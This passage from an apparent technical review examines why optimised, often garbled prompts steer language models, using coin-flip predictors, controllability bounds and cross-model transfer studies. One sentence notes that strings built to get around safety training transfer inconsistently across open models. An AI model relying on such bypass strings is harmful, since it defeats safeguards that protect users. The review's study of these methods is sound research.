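The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, studied this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. In their main example, every training sequence came from one of two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. They wanted a prompt that would make the predictor give heads a 70% chance on the next flip. The natural choice would be a sequence with about 70% heads.

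Take three heads and two tails. The 70% coin produces a given sequence of this kind with probability $0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0309$, and the 20% coin with probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0051$. The weight of the 70% coin is therefore

$$\frac{0.0309}{0.0309 + 0.0051} = 0.858,$$

and the predicted share of heads is $0.858 \times 70\% + 0.142 \times 20\% = 62.9\%$. The table compares this prompt with three others.

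| Prompt | Odds in favour of the 70% coin | Weight of the 70% coin | Predicted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 6 to 1 | 0.858 | 62.9% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 56 to 1 | 0.983 | 69.1% |
| 5 heads | 525 to 1 | 0.998 | 69.9% |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 339 to 1 | 0.997 | 69.9% |

The training data contained only two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. The best prompt of up to five flips for the 70% coin is all heads, although that coin lands heads five times in a row only 17% of the time. The prompt only has to rule out the 20% coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, and each tail divides them by about 2.7. Someone who knew the goal but not the training data would have no reason to choose all heads.

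The last row shows that a typical sequence also works if it is long enough. In a harder task, with a coin whose bias switched back and forth, typical prompts had to be three to eight times as long as the best prompt to work equally well.

The best prompt changes with the training data. When every coin bias was equally common in training, the best ten-flip prompt for predicting ten flips of a 70% coin was seven heads and three tails, which matches the coin's bias. When coins that favour tails were more common in training, the best prompt was eight heads and two tails, because the extra head offsets the predictor's learned bias towards tails.

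The best prompt can be stranger when the target task was absent from training. Suppose a predictor trained on the 20% and 70% coins must predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best prompt of up to ten flips is five heads and five tails. After this prompt, the predictor gives heads a 59.8% probability, because an even split fits the 70% coin better than the 20% coin but doesn't rule out the 20% coin.

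### From coin flips to garbled text

Five heads in a row is an unusual prompt for the task, but it isn't garbled. An ideal predictor trained on the two coins predicts it easily, with a perplexity of 1.6, compared with 2 for random guessing and 2.2 for three heads followed by two tails. In contrast, the strings that Deng and colleagues found had a far higher average perplexity under GPT-2 than random guessing would give. The coin example therefore explains why an effective prompt can look unlike the task, but not why it can look unlike any text.

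A larger vocabulary could supply the missing part, because only the ratio of probabilities matters. Suppose that "good" makes up 1% of the tokens in positive reviews and 0.5% in negative ones. It favours a positive review by two to one. A rare word fragment might occur once in a million tokens in positive reviews and once in a billion in negative ones, which favours a positive review by a thousand to one. A search for the strongest evidence would select the fragment, which fits the finding that evil twins use rarer tokens than natural prompts. But such fragments appear so rarely in training data that a real model may not learn the ratio accurately.

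In an appendix, Wenliang and colleagues split the quality of a prompting strategy into two terms:

$$\mathrm{MI}(s; x) - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{intended}}(x \mid s) \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}(x \mid s)\big)\big].$$

The first term, the mutual information, is high if each prompt clearly indicates which text should follow. The second subtracts a penalty if the model's predictions differ from the intended ones. A private code in which "A" stands for one coin and "B" for the other would make the first term high but incur the penalty, because the model never learned the code. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that an optimal prompt might look like gibberish to a person yet be perfectly matched to the model. This is a conjecture, since their searches on language models included no garbled text.

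*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) points out that untypical prompts can also make a predictor less certain. Typical text usually narrows the range of likely sources. But suppose 99% of coins are fair and 1% always land tails. The predictor starts out almost certain that the coin is fair, and only a run of tails can make it less certain. After seven tails in a row, the probability that the coin is the rare kind is 56%. Something similar may happen when putting "disappointing" before a film review corrects GPT-2's preference for the answer "positive".

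### Many prompts that are almost equally good

In the coin tasks, Wenliang and colleagues tried every prompt of up to 15 flips. Unlike GCG or AutoPrompt, this search could not miss a better prompt within that length. Across all their tasks, they trained 1,140 small networks and ran more than 250,000 such searches. Even so, repeated searches often returned different prompts.

The differences between good prompts were often tiny. In the two-coin example, five heads lead to a prediction of 69.9%, four heads to 69.7% and three heads to 68.9%. The researchers call this a flat landscape because many prompts are almost as good as the best one. Chance differences in the test data therefore determine which one scores best. If a sample of ten flips contains only six heads, a prompt of two heads and one tail fits it better than one of all heads.

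More test data does not always make a search more reliable. When prompts have up to five flips and the test data are single flips, the researchers' formula implies that a search picks the right prompt 65% of the time with 10 test flips, 55% with 100 and 68% with 10,000. When the training coins had every possible bias, the landscape was much less flat, and searches became more reliable with more data.

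If dozens of strings are nearly tied, the winner's tokens may be an accident of the sample. This hardly affects performance, but it limits what anyone can learn from the wording of one searched prompt.

### Slot machines and film reviews

The researchers also tested the common advice to show a model examples of expert behaviour. They used slot machines with two levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The training data were records of players with different levels of skill. Each record contained eight moves on one machine, followed by 300 moves by the same player on another. The first eight moves could therefore reveal the player's skill but nothing about the second machine.

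At test time, the prompt consisted of eight invented moves and their outcomes, and the model then played on a new machine. The researchers tried all 65,536 possible prompts. In the best ones, the player tries one lever, wins nothing, switches to the other and keeps winning. The model won more after these prompts than after demonstrations of the same length by an expert strategy called Thompson sampling. The demonstrations had to be about four times as long to do equally well.

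The reason is again the strength of the evidence. If two levers give about the same reward, even an expert's choices look almost random. When one lever is clearly better, a skilled player sticks with it and an unskilled one often does not, so a few moves are enough to tell them apart. Four prompts tied for best, and a search had to simulate 100,000 games to find one of them about 80% of the time. With the ideal predictor, prompts chosen from only 1,000 shorter games got nearly as much reward.

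Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote positive and negative candidate prompts, and the researchers measured how well each helped the models predict reviews of a given sentiment. They needed about 1,700 reviews to pick one of the best candidates half the time, whereas prompt searches typically use about 200.

The prompt "Already forgetting about it." was among the best for GPT-2 on both negative and positive reviews. This fits the idea that an effective prompt needn't match the task. But all the candidates were readable, so the experiment can't show whether a garbled prompt would have done better.

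Wenliang and colleagues call their coin sequences drastic simplifications of language and make no definite claims about large models. For example, the ideal predictor's output depends only on the number of heads and tails, whereas order matters a great deal in language. The theory also leaves out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, which lets a user prompt a chat model with "Give me a sequence of 70% ones."

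They suggest that such training may even out the model's predictions. If so, the best prompts for chat models should look more like the task. That would be another reason why generators that write for chat models have produced readable text.

### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

The evidence account concerns which prompt is best. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies the related question of how far any short prompt can change a model's output. Its definitions come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a desired state.

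They start with a fixed piece of text $x_0$ and put a prompt of up to $k$ tokens in front of it. The model then outputs its most probable next token. A token $y$ is reachable if at least one such prompt makes the model output it, and $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ is the set of all reachable tokens. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of texts and target tokens if

$$\Pr\{y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon.$$

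If prompts of ten tokens can reach 97% of the targets, for example, then $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens on three models, all released in 2023. They built the shortest prompts one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each step, and used GCG for prompts of four or more tokens. The table shows how many targets they reached.

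| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real next token in the passage | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rates most probable | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token of any rank, from most to least probable | 46.4% | – | – |

The last row is the most surprising. Most of its targets are tokens to which the model assigns very low probability after the given text, yet short prompts made almost half of them the top prediction. Among the targets that were reached, improbable ones did not generally need longer prompts than probable ones.

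These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They may also overstate how strange the effect is. The search could use any token, including the target itself, so some prompts may have worked by giving the model a word to repeat. The researchers also tested control over only one token, which is much easier than controlling a whole answer.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much a prompt can control a single attention layer. The fixed text partly determines the layer's output, and each prompt token can shift that output only so far. If the fixed text's contribution has a component pointing away from the target that is larger than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it. Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors. A full model has many layers with other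 calculations between them, so the theorem does not show which tokens no prompt can make the whole model produce. *When control meets large language models* (2026) still describes a lower bound from searches and an upper bound only for attention.

Short prompts can thus have very large effects. This is compatible with the evidence account, but also with gibberish taking the model outside its training distribution. Bhargava and colleagues quote earlier work by Soatto and colleagues, who limited their theory to meaningful sentences because they could not predict what a model would output outside that distribution.

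### Strong evidence or unshaped behaviour

On the evidence account, a garbled string works because its tokens are strong clues given the training data. The alternative is that training never shaped the model's response to such strings. The model still produces some output for every string, so a search through enough of them will find some whose output happens to score well. Several experiments should turn out differently depending on which account is right.

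| Experiment | If the string is strong evidence | If the behaviour is unshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on the same data from new random weights | The string still works | The string often fails |
| Change which words go together in the training data | The best strings change to match | The best strings change unpredictably |
| Allow longer prompts | Readable prompts catch up | Garbled strings can keep their lead |
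| Count the string's tokens in the training data | Their effects follow the counts | Their effects have little to do with the counts |

Tests on other existing models, which the next section covers, resemble the first experiment, but those models usually differ in their training data as well. The second experiment would be the most direct. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, but with two place names swapped throughout one copy, and then run the same search on both.

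Some garbled prompts clearly contain clues to the output. "Consecrated" led BERT to predict "bishop", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a continuation from Arizona to Canada. But such words can't explain every token in those strings, and a single string may contain both real clues and accidental tokens.

Genewein and colleagues provide evidence that unfamiliar input can have effects that familiar input cannot. They trained small networks on flips of coins of every bias, then searched for six-position prompts that would make the networks predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. None of the 64 possible sequences of real flips produced ideal predictions, but a soft prompt of the same length did, using vectors that never occurred in training.

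Soft prompts even worked on a Transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, so no string can be evidence of anything for it. With them, its predictions were close to ideal for sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used for tuning, but worsened rapidly beyond that length. Prompts made of real flips had no useful effect on this network. The earlier experiments with a fully randomised BERT followed the same pattern. Soft prompts reached about 20% accuracy, while AutoPrompt reached 0%.

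Discrete prompts therefore seem to depend more than soft prompts do on what the model has learned. But six coin flips allow only 64 combinations, and a search over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has far more chances to find a prompt that works by accident. A trained model may also respond in unplanned ways to new combinations of familiar tokens, which a test on random weights would not reveal.

Training also limited how the networks responded to soft prompts, a kind of input they had never seen. Genewein and colleagues tried to make the trained networks predict a mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 80%. In theory, no sequence of flips can make an ideal predictor trained on coins of every bias do this, since more flips only make it surer of a single bias. Soft prompts improved the networks' predictions but could not make them ideal either.

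The evidence account can't explain one result from the coin experiments of Wenliang and colleagues. When networks trained on the 20% and 70% coins had to predict a 60% coin, many searches with prompts of up to 15 flips ended near ten heads and five tails. Searches on the ideal predictor showed no such cluster, and the researchers could not explain the cluster from the training data. The searches found this quirk even though the networks were tiny, almost perfectly trained and limited to two tokens.

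A developer who knows the training data could in principle predict which strings act as strong evidence, and so anticipate that a prompt generator might exploit them. Finding quirks of the individual network would require a search on that network.

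## Do the strings work on other models?

Testing a string on other models helps show whether it works because of an accident in one network's weights or because of associations in the training text. Several groups have taken prompts found on one model, the source, and used them unchanged on another, the target.

### Three comparisons

A transferred prompt's score means little without something to compare it with. Let $A_{s\to t}$ be the score on target $t$ of a prompt found on source $s$. Three differences are useful:

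$$\text{change} = A_{s\to t} - A_{s\to s}, \qquad \text{shortfall} = A_{t\to t} - A_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{gain} = A_{s\to t} - A_{\text{plain}\to t}.$$

The change is the difference between the prompt's scores on the model it was optimised on and on the target model. The shortfall is how far it scores on the target below a prompt found by searching on that model. The gain is how far it scores on the target above a plain or random prompt.

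Deng and colleagues trained two-token prompts for classifying film reviews on RoBERTa-base, where they scored 88.2%. On RoBERTa-large, the same prompts scored 89.9%, which was 0.8 points below prompts trained directly on that model and 7.1 points above a hand-written prompt.

The change in a prompt's score from one model to another is easy to misread because it also depends on how good each model is at the task. A stronger model may score higher with almost any prompt, so a prompt can seem to work better on that model even if it suits the model badly.

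### Film reviews on seven models

Deng and colleagues trained such prompts on three sizes of RoBERTa and four of GPT-2, then tried them on all seven models. In their chart of the results, the caption and axis labels contradict each other about whether the rows or the columns are the source models, meaning those the prompts were trained on. The figures below are based on reading the rows as the source models, because only that reading fits the paper's statement that prompts from RoBERTa-base do as well or better on RoBERTa-large.

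| Found on | Tested on | On its source | On the target | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Distilled RoBERTa | 90.7% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Distilled RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large | 78.5% | 77.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-2-medium | RoBERTa-large | 82.1% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | GPT-2-large | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Distilled RoBERTa | GPT-2-large | 78.5% | 59.8% | 88.1% |

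The third and fourth rows show that prompts can transfer between a masked model and a left-to-right model with almost no shortfall. The transfer in the last row failed, since guessing would give about 50%. Across all 42 pairs of different models, transferred prompts averaged 76.4%, compared with 82.9% for prompts trained on the target models.

Deng and colleagues suggest training prompts on a small model, which takes less compute, and then using them on a large one. This worked with prompts from RoBERTa-base, but prompts from distilled RoBERTa did worse on RoBERTa-large than the hand-written prompt. Prompts trained this way therefore still need to be tested on the large model.

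Emphatic words such as "Absolutely" and "downright" explain some of the successful transfer. Many of the trained prompts contained them, so the researchers combined a few by hand and placed them before the blank.

| Text before the blank | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely | 91.7% | 87.8% |
| Really downright | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| Absolutely Absolutely | 89.2% | 72.3% |
| Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute | 92.7% | 73.8% |

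The one-word prompt "Absolutely" does about as well on GPT-2-large and RoBERTa-large as prompts trained on each model. A strong judgement often follows the word in English, so any model trained on enough English should give "great" or "terrible" a high probability at the blank. But repeating the word lowers GPT-2-large's score by 15 points and RoBERTa-large's by less than three. The effect of the word's meaning seems to transfer between models better than the effect of repeating it.

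Deng and colleagues also found strings without recognisable words, such as "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80% on news topics with RoBERTa-large. Testing only such strings for transfer would be more informative, because a success couldn't be due to common English words.

For rewriting reviews, the researchers tested prompts trained on one size of GPT-2 on the other sizes. All the trained prompts did better than random tokens on every model, but hand-written prompts generally did better than the trained ones on the two largest models. Prompts trained on GPT-2-xl beat the hand-written average on that model, so the weaker prompts must have come mainly from smaller models.

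### Garbled requests on commercial models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 then marked each response from 1 to 3 according to how well it answered the original request. These are some of the results:

| Model | Mark of 3 | Mark of 2 | Mark of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
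| Llama2-7b-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Gemini Pro got more top marks than the source, and GPT-4 got only nine fewer than the source. GPT-4 and Llama2-7b-chat got nearly the same number of top marks, but GPT-4 failed completely on 31 requests and Llama on seven. One possible reason is that some models ask what a garbled request means instead of guessing, which could be sensible but would count as a failure under this marking scheme. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

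We can't tell whether the search made the prompts better or worse for other models, because the test does not include scores for the readable guesses from which the searches started. For the twin about aerating soil, the guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", and an answer to that might well have earned a 3 for "Name two ways to aerate soil".

The marks are also a much looser test than the KL divergence that the search minimised, because a response can fully answer a request even if the original prompt would rarely have produced it.

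### Facts on 15 models

Rakotonirina had earlier studied transfer with another group in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*. They ran AutoPrompt on 15 models from before 2021, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, to find five-token prompts for the factual relations in LAMA. To make the scores comparable, they kept only facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary.

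Prompts found on BERT-base scored 50.1% on that model and averaged 25.2% on the other 14. Prompts found on those 14 models themselves averaged 31.6%, so the transferred prompts fell short by about six points. Most of the 25-point drop from BERT-base occurs because the other models score lower even with their own prompts. The transferred prompts beat the hand-written ones, which averaged 21.1%, on 12 of the 14 models.

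The transferred prompts may still be making common answers more likely rather than helping the models recall facts. The earlier controls on BERT showed that this effect accounted for much of AutoPrompt's lead, and a string that includes "Antarctica" could have the same effect in many models. In the 15-model study, always giving each relation's most common answer would score 26.9%, slightly more than the transferred prompts averaged. Masking the subjects on each target model and subtracting its default answers would show how much of the four-point gain comes from more than guessing common answers.

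The group also tried to make prompts less dependent on one model by splitting AutoPrompt's two steps between two models. They used the first model's gradients to shortlist tokens, then chose the tokens that worked best on the second. The next table shows the best combination.

| Prompts | On BERT-base | On T5-large | Average on the 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 34.8% | 28.2% | 20.5% |
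| Found on BERT-base | 50.1% | 32.3% | 24.7% |
| Found on T5-large | 20.8% | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| Shortlisted by BERT-base, chosen by T5-large | 41.1% | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| Found on each target itself | 50.1% | 42.0% | 30.7% |

On models not used in the search, the combination closed nearly half the gap between prompts found on BERT-base and prompts found on each target model itself. It lost nine points on BERT-base, but on T5-large it beat the prompts found using that model alone, so the ordinary search on T5-large had missed better prompts.

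How well the remedy works depends on which models are used. When GPT-2-medium replaced T5-large in the second step, BERT-base's prompts transferred barely better than without a second model. When T5-large produced the shortlist and GPT-2-medium chose from it, the average over all 15 models was 16.0%, lower than the 18.9% for T5-large alone.

### Small to large or large to small

Two of these papers disagree about how model size affects transfer. Deng and colleagues report that prompts from small models work well on large ones, while prompts from large models perform much worse on small ones. They suggest that the small models lack some of the structure that the prompts activate. Melamed and colleagues report the reverse for Pythia, whose models share the same training data in the same order.

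Both conclusions rest on comparisons with the source model. Melamed and colleagues divided the KL divergence of each cold-started Pythia string on the new model by its divergence on the source model. Strings from the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had a divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Strings from the larger model had a divergence of 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

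But the small model is easier to match, and most of the asymmetry disappears when strings from the other model are compared with strings found on the model itself. On the small model, strings from the large model had a divergence of 18.0, 35% worse than the 13.3 for strings found on it. On the large model, strings from the small model had a divergence of 28.5, 44% worse than the 19.7 for strings found on it.

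The same correction changes the result for film reviews. Prompts found on RoBERTa-large scored 14 points lower when moved to distilled RoBERTa, but prompts found on distilled RoBERTa itself scored only 1.7 points higher than the moved ones. The next table averages the two papers' mean scores over all pairs of model sizes within a family.

| Comparison | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|
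| Film-review accuracy, against the source | 1.4 points higher | 12.8 points lower |
| Film-review accuracy, against the target's own prompts | 6.8 points lower | 4.6 points lower |
| Pythia divergence, against the source | 56% higher | 2% higher |
| Pythia divergence, against the target's own prompts | 25% higher | 24% higher |

In these experiments, larger models tended to have both higher accuracy, which is good, and higher divergence, which is bad. Moving a prompt to a larger model therefore looks like a success on one measure and a failure on the other. The papers' results no longer conflict when transferred prompts are compared with prompts optimised on the target model itself. For film reviews, prompts may transfer slightly better from larger to smaller models, but there are only nine pairs in each direction, and the two worst small-to-large results both come from prompts trained on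 the smallest model in a family.

A prompt can keep its accuracy on a new model while reproducing the original prompt's outputs poorly. Suppose the original prompt gives "great" a probability of 0.20 and "terrible" 0.01 on the target model, while a transferred prompt gives them 0.03 and 0.01. A classifier that picks the more probable word still correctly outputs "positive", but "great" has become almost seven times less probable, which adds to the divergence whenever that word occurs.

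Other results on size are mixed. In the study of factual recall, prompts from larger sources had larger shortfalls, with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers had no clear explanation, but the searches on larger models may have been weak. On the two largest GPT-2 models, AutoPrompt scored only 12.9% and 15.4%, less than the hand-written prompts, and strings that do poorly on the model they were optimised on are unlikely to do well on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports the small-to-large advantage on current models in only a few cases.

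### Readable prompts that lose their benefit

Readable text does not guarantee transfer either. Batorski and colleagues tried the stories and rituals that raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on two smaller models. They describe transfer across models and across sets of questions as generally poor. The table compares the transferred prompts with the best prompts of the same kind found on each smaller model and with the best of seven general-purpose prompts.

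| Questions | Target | Found on OLMo | Found on the target | Best general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 37.8% | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23.7% | 24.7% | 20.0% |
| Medicine | Llama-3.2-1B | 38.4% | 40.4% | 40.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.0% | 40.2% | 42.3% |

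The shortfall is about five points or less in five of the six cases, with one large exception on school mathematics. By that standard, the strings transfer between models better than Batorski and colleagues suggest.

The gain that OLMo got from its prompts did not transfer to the two small models. OLMo's prompt for school mathematics scored 89.7% on OLMo, almost 13 points above the best general prompt. On both small models, that prompt and most of the others did worse than the best general prompt. The shortfalls are small mainly because searching on these models had achieved little.

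Using a prompt on different questions lowered scores far more. OLMo solved only 14.2% of the school mathematics problems with its prompt for medical questions. Llama-3.2-1B solved 2.0% with it and Qwen3.5-0.8B 0.1%. When OLMo used its mathematics prompt on the medical questions, its score fell only from 49.0% to 37.2%. Answer format probably explains the difference. The medical questions are multiple choice, and a prompt that makes a model reply with an option letter leaves almost no chance of solving a problem whose answer is a number.

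Both mathematics sets require worked-out answers, and on OLMo, prompts optimised for one set lost little accuracy on the other. OLMo solved 84.8% of the school problems with the prompt for competition problems. These results fit the earlier evidence that much of the benefit came from controlling the form and length of the answer.

### What might predict transfer

Shared words are the most obvious possible explanation for why some prompts transfer better than others. In the study of factual recall, the three sets of prompts whose shortlist came from BERT-base were 82% to 89% real English words, and they scored an average of 27% to 29% across all 15 models. The three sets with shortlists from other models were 69% to 73% real words and scored an average of 16% to 19%. But the choice of model for the shortlist could cause both differences. Within the BERT-base group, the set with the most real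 words did not transfer best.

The researchers tested other properties of the strings with less success.

- Similarity in meaning to hand-written prompts had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on the model that made the shortlist. But the prompts from BERT-base and T5-large together were less similar to hand-written ones than those from BERT-base alone, and they transferred better.
- The better-transferring combination kept 28% of its accuracy after shuffling, compared with 23% for BERT-base alone. T5-large's own prompts kept 36%, yet they transferred poorly.
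- When the researchers deleted the last token, prompts from BERT-base lost most of their accuracy. Those from the combination depended on it less, but they may have inherited this from T5-large.

Strings should transfer more easily between models that share a tokenizer. AutoPrompt produced text such as "slalomgraphers" and "publishedtoon", which the source model receives as the tokens that the search selected. A target model with a different vocabulary may split the same letters in other places, producing tokens that the search did not select. RoBERTa and GPT-2 use the same tokenizer, which may be one reason RLPrompt's strings could transfer between them.

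Shared training text seems to help prompts transfer between models, but it is not enough on its own. BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT all learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT-base's prompts scored 47.0% on BERT-large, close to the 49.5% for prompts found by searching on BERT-large directly. On DistilBERT they scored 15.8%, about half the 29.8% from a direct search. Wallace and colleagues had noted in 2019 that the models they tested their triggers on were all trained on the same dataset, so their results did not show whether triggers would transfer to unrelated models.

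The Pythia results come closest to the retraining experiment proposed in the theory section, since those models share their data and tokenizer. Strings optimised on one model and tested on another had divergences about 25% higher than strings optimised on the target itself, which suggests that part of their effect depends on the individual network. It is harder to judge how much of the rest comes from the shared data, because the strings matched the original sentences poorly even on the models they were optimised on, and Melamed and colleagues give no divergence for random strings.

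The rare tokens that Melamed and colleagues found in garbled twins could also hinder transfer. Two models have fewer chances to learn the same association with a token they seldom encounter. To test this, researchers could search twice on the same source model, once with all tokens and once with only common ones, and compare how much effectiveness each set of strings loses on other models.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models and found that strings meant to get around safety training transferred inconsistently between them. Earlier reports had described broad transfer.

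Newer studies of ordinary tasks also find that how well a prompt works on its source model is a poor guide to how well it works on others. The chess benchmark tested the best prompt for each of seven models on seven others, using the same 559 puzzles. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven others worse. Only the prompt for Jev 1.13 improved all seven, by between 0.18 points (one puzzle) and 3.10 points.

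The benchmark picked each prompt because it scored highest in a single run on the test puzzles. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so some of the prompt's advantage on the source model should disappear even when that model solves the same puzzles again. Luck alone would not make the prompt harmful to other models, but it can exaggerate how much performance the prompt loses on them.

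*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moves optimised system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chat model, from one model to another and compares individual answers as well as scores. The second model's accuracy changed little, and on average 90.4% of its answers matched those it gave with its usual prompt. So a small change in accuracy can mean that the new prompt had little effect, rather than that its benefit carried over.

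The table below shows the main results. Lower KL divergence is better, and a dash means the study does not report that comparison. The plain prompts are hand-written, except in the last two rows, which use the best general prompt.

| Study | Source | Target | Measure | Transferred | Searched on target | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Film-review accuracy | 89.9% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
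| | Distilled RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large | Film-review accuracy | 77.2% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| | RoBERTa-large | Distilled RoBERTa | Film-review accuracy | 76.8% | 78.5% | – |
| Melamed and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Gemini Pro | Top marks from GPT-4 | 75 of 100 | – | – |
| | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | Top marks from GPT-4 | 62 of 100 | – | – |
| | Vicuna-7B | Claude 3 Haiku | Top marks from GPT-4 | 36 of 100 | – | – |
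| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | KL divergence | 28.5 | 19.7 | – |
| | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-70M | KL divergence | 18.0 | 13.3 | – |
| *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* | BERT-base | 14 other models | Factual recall | 25.2% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| | BERT-base with T5-large | 13 other models | Factual recall | 27.4% | 30.7% | 20.5% |
| Batorski and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | School mathematics | 36.5% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
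| | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | School mathematics | 37.8% | 53.2% | 53.7% |
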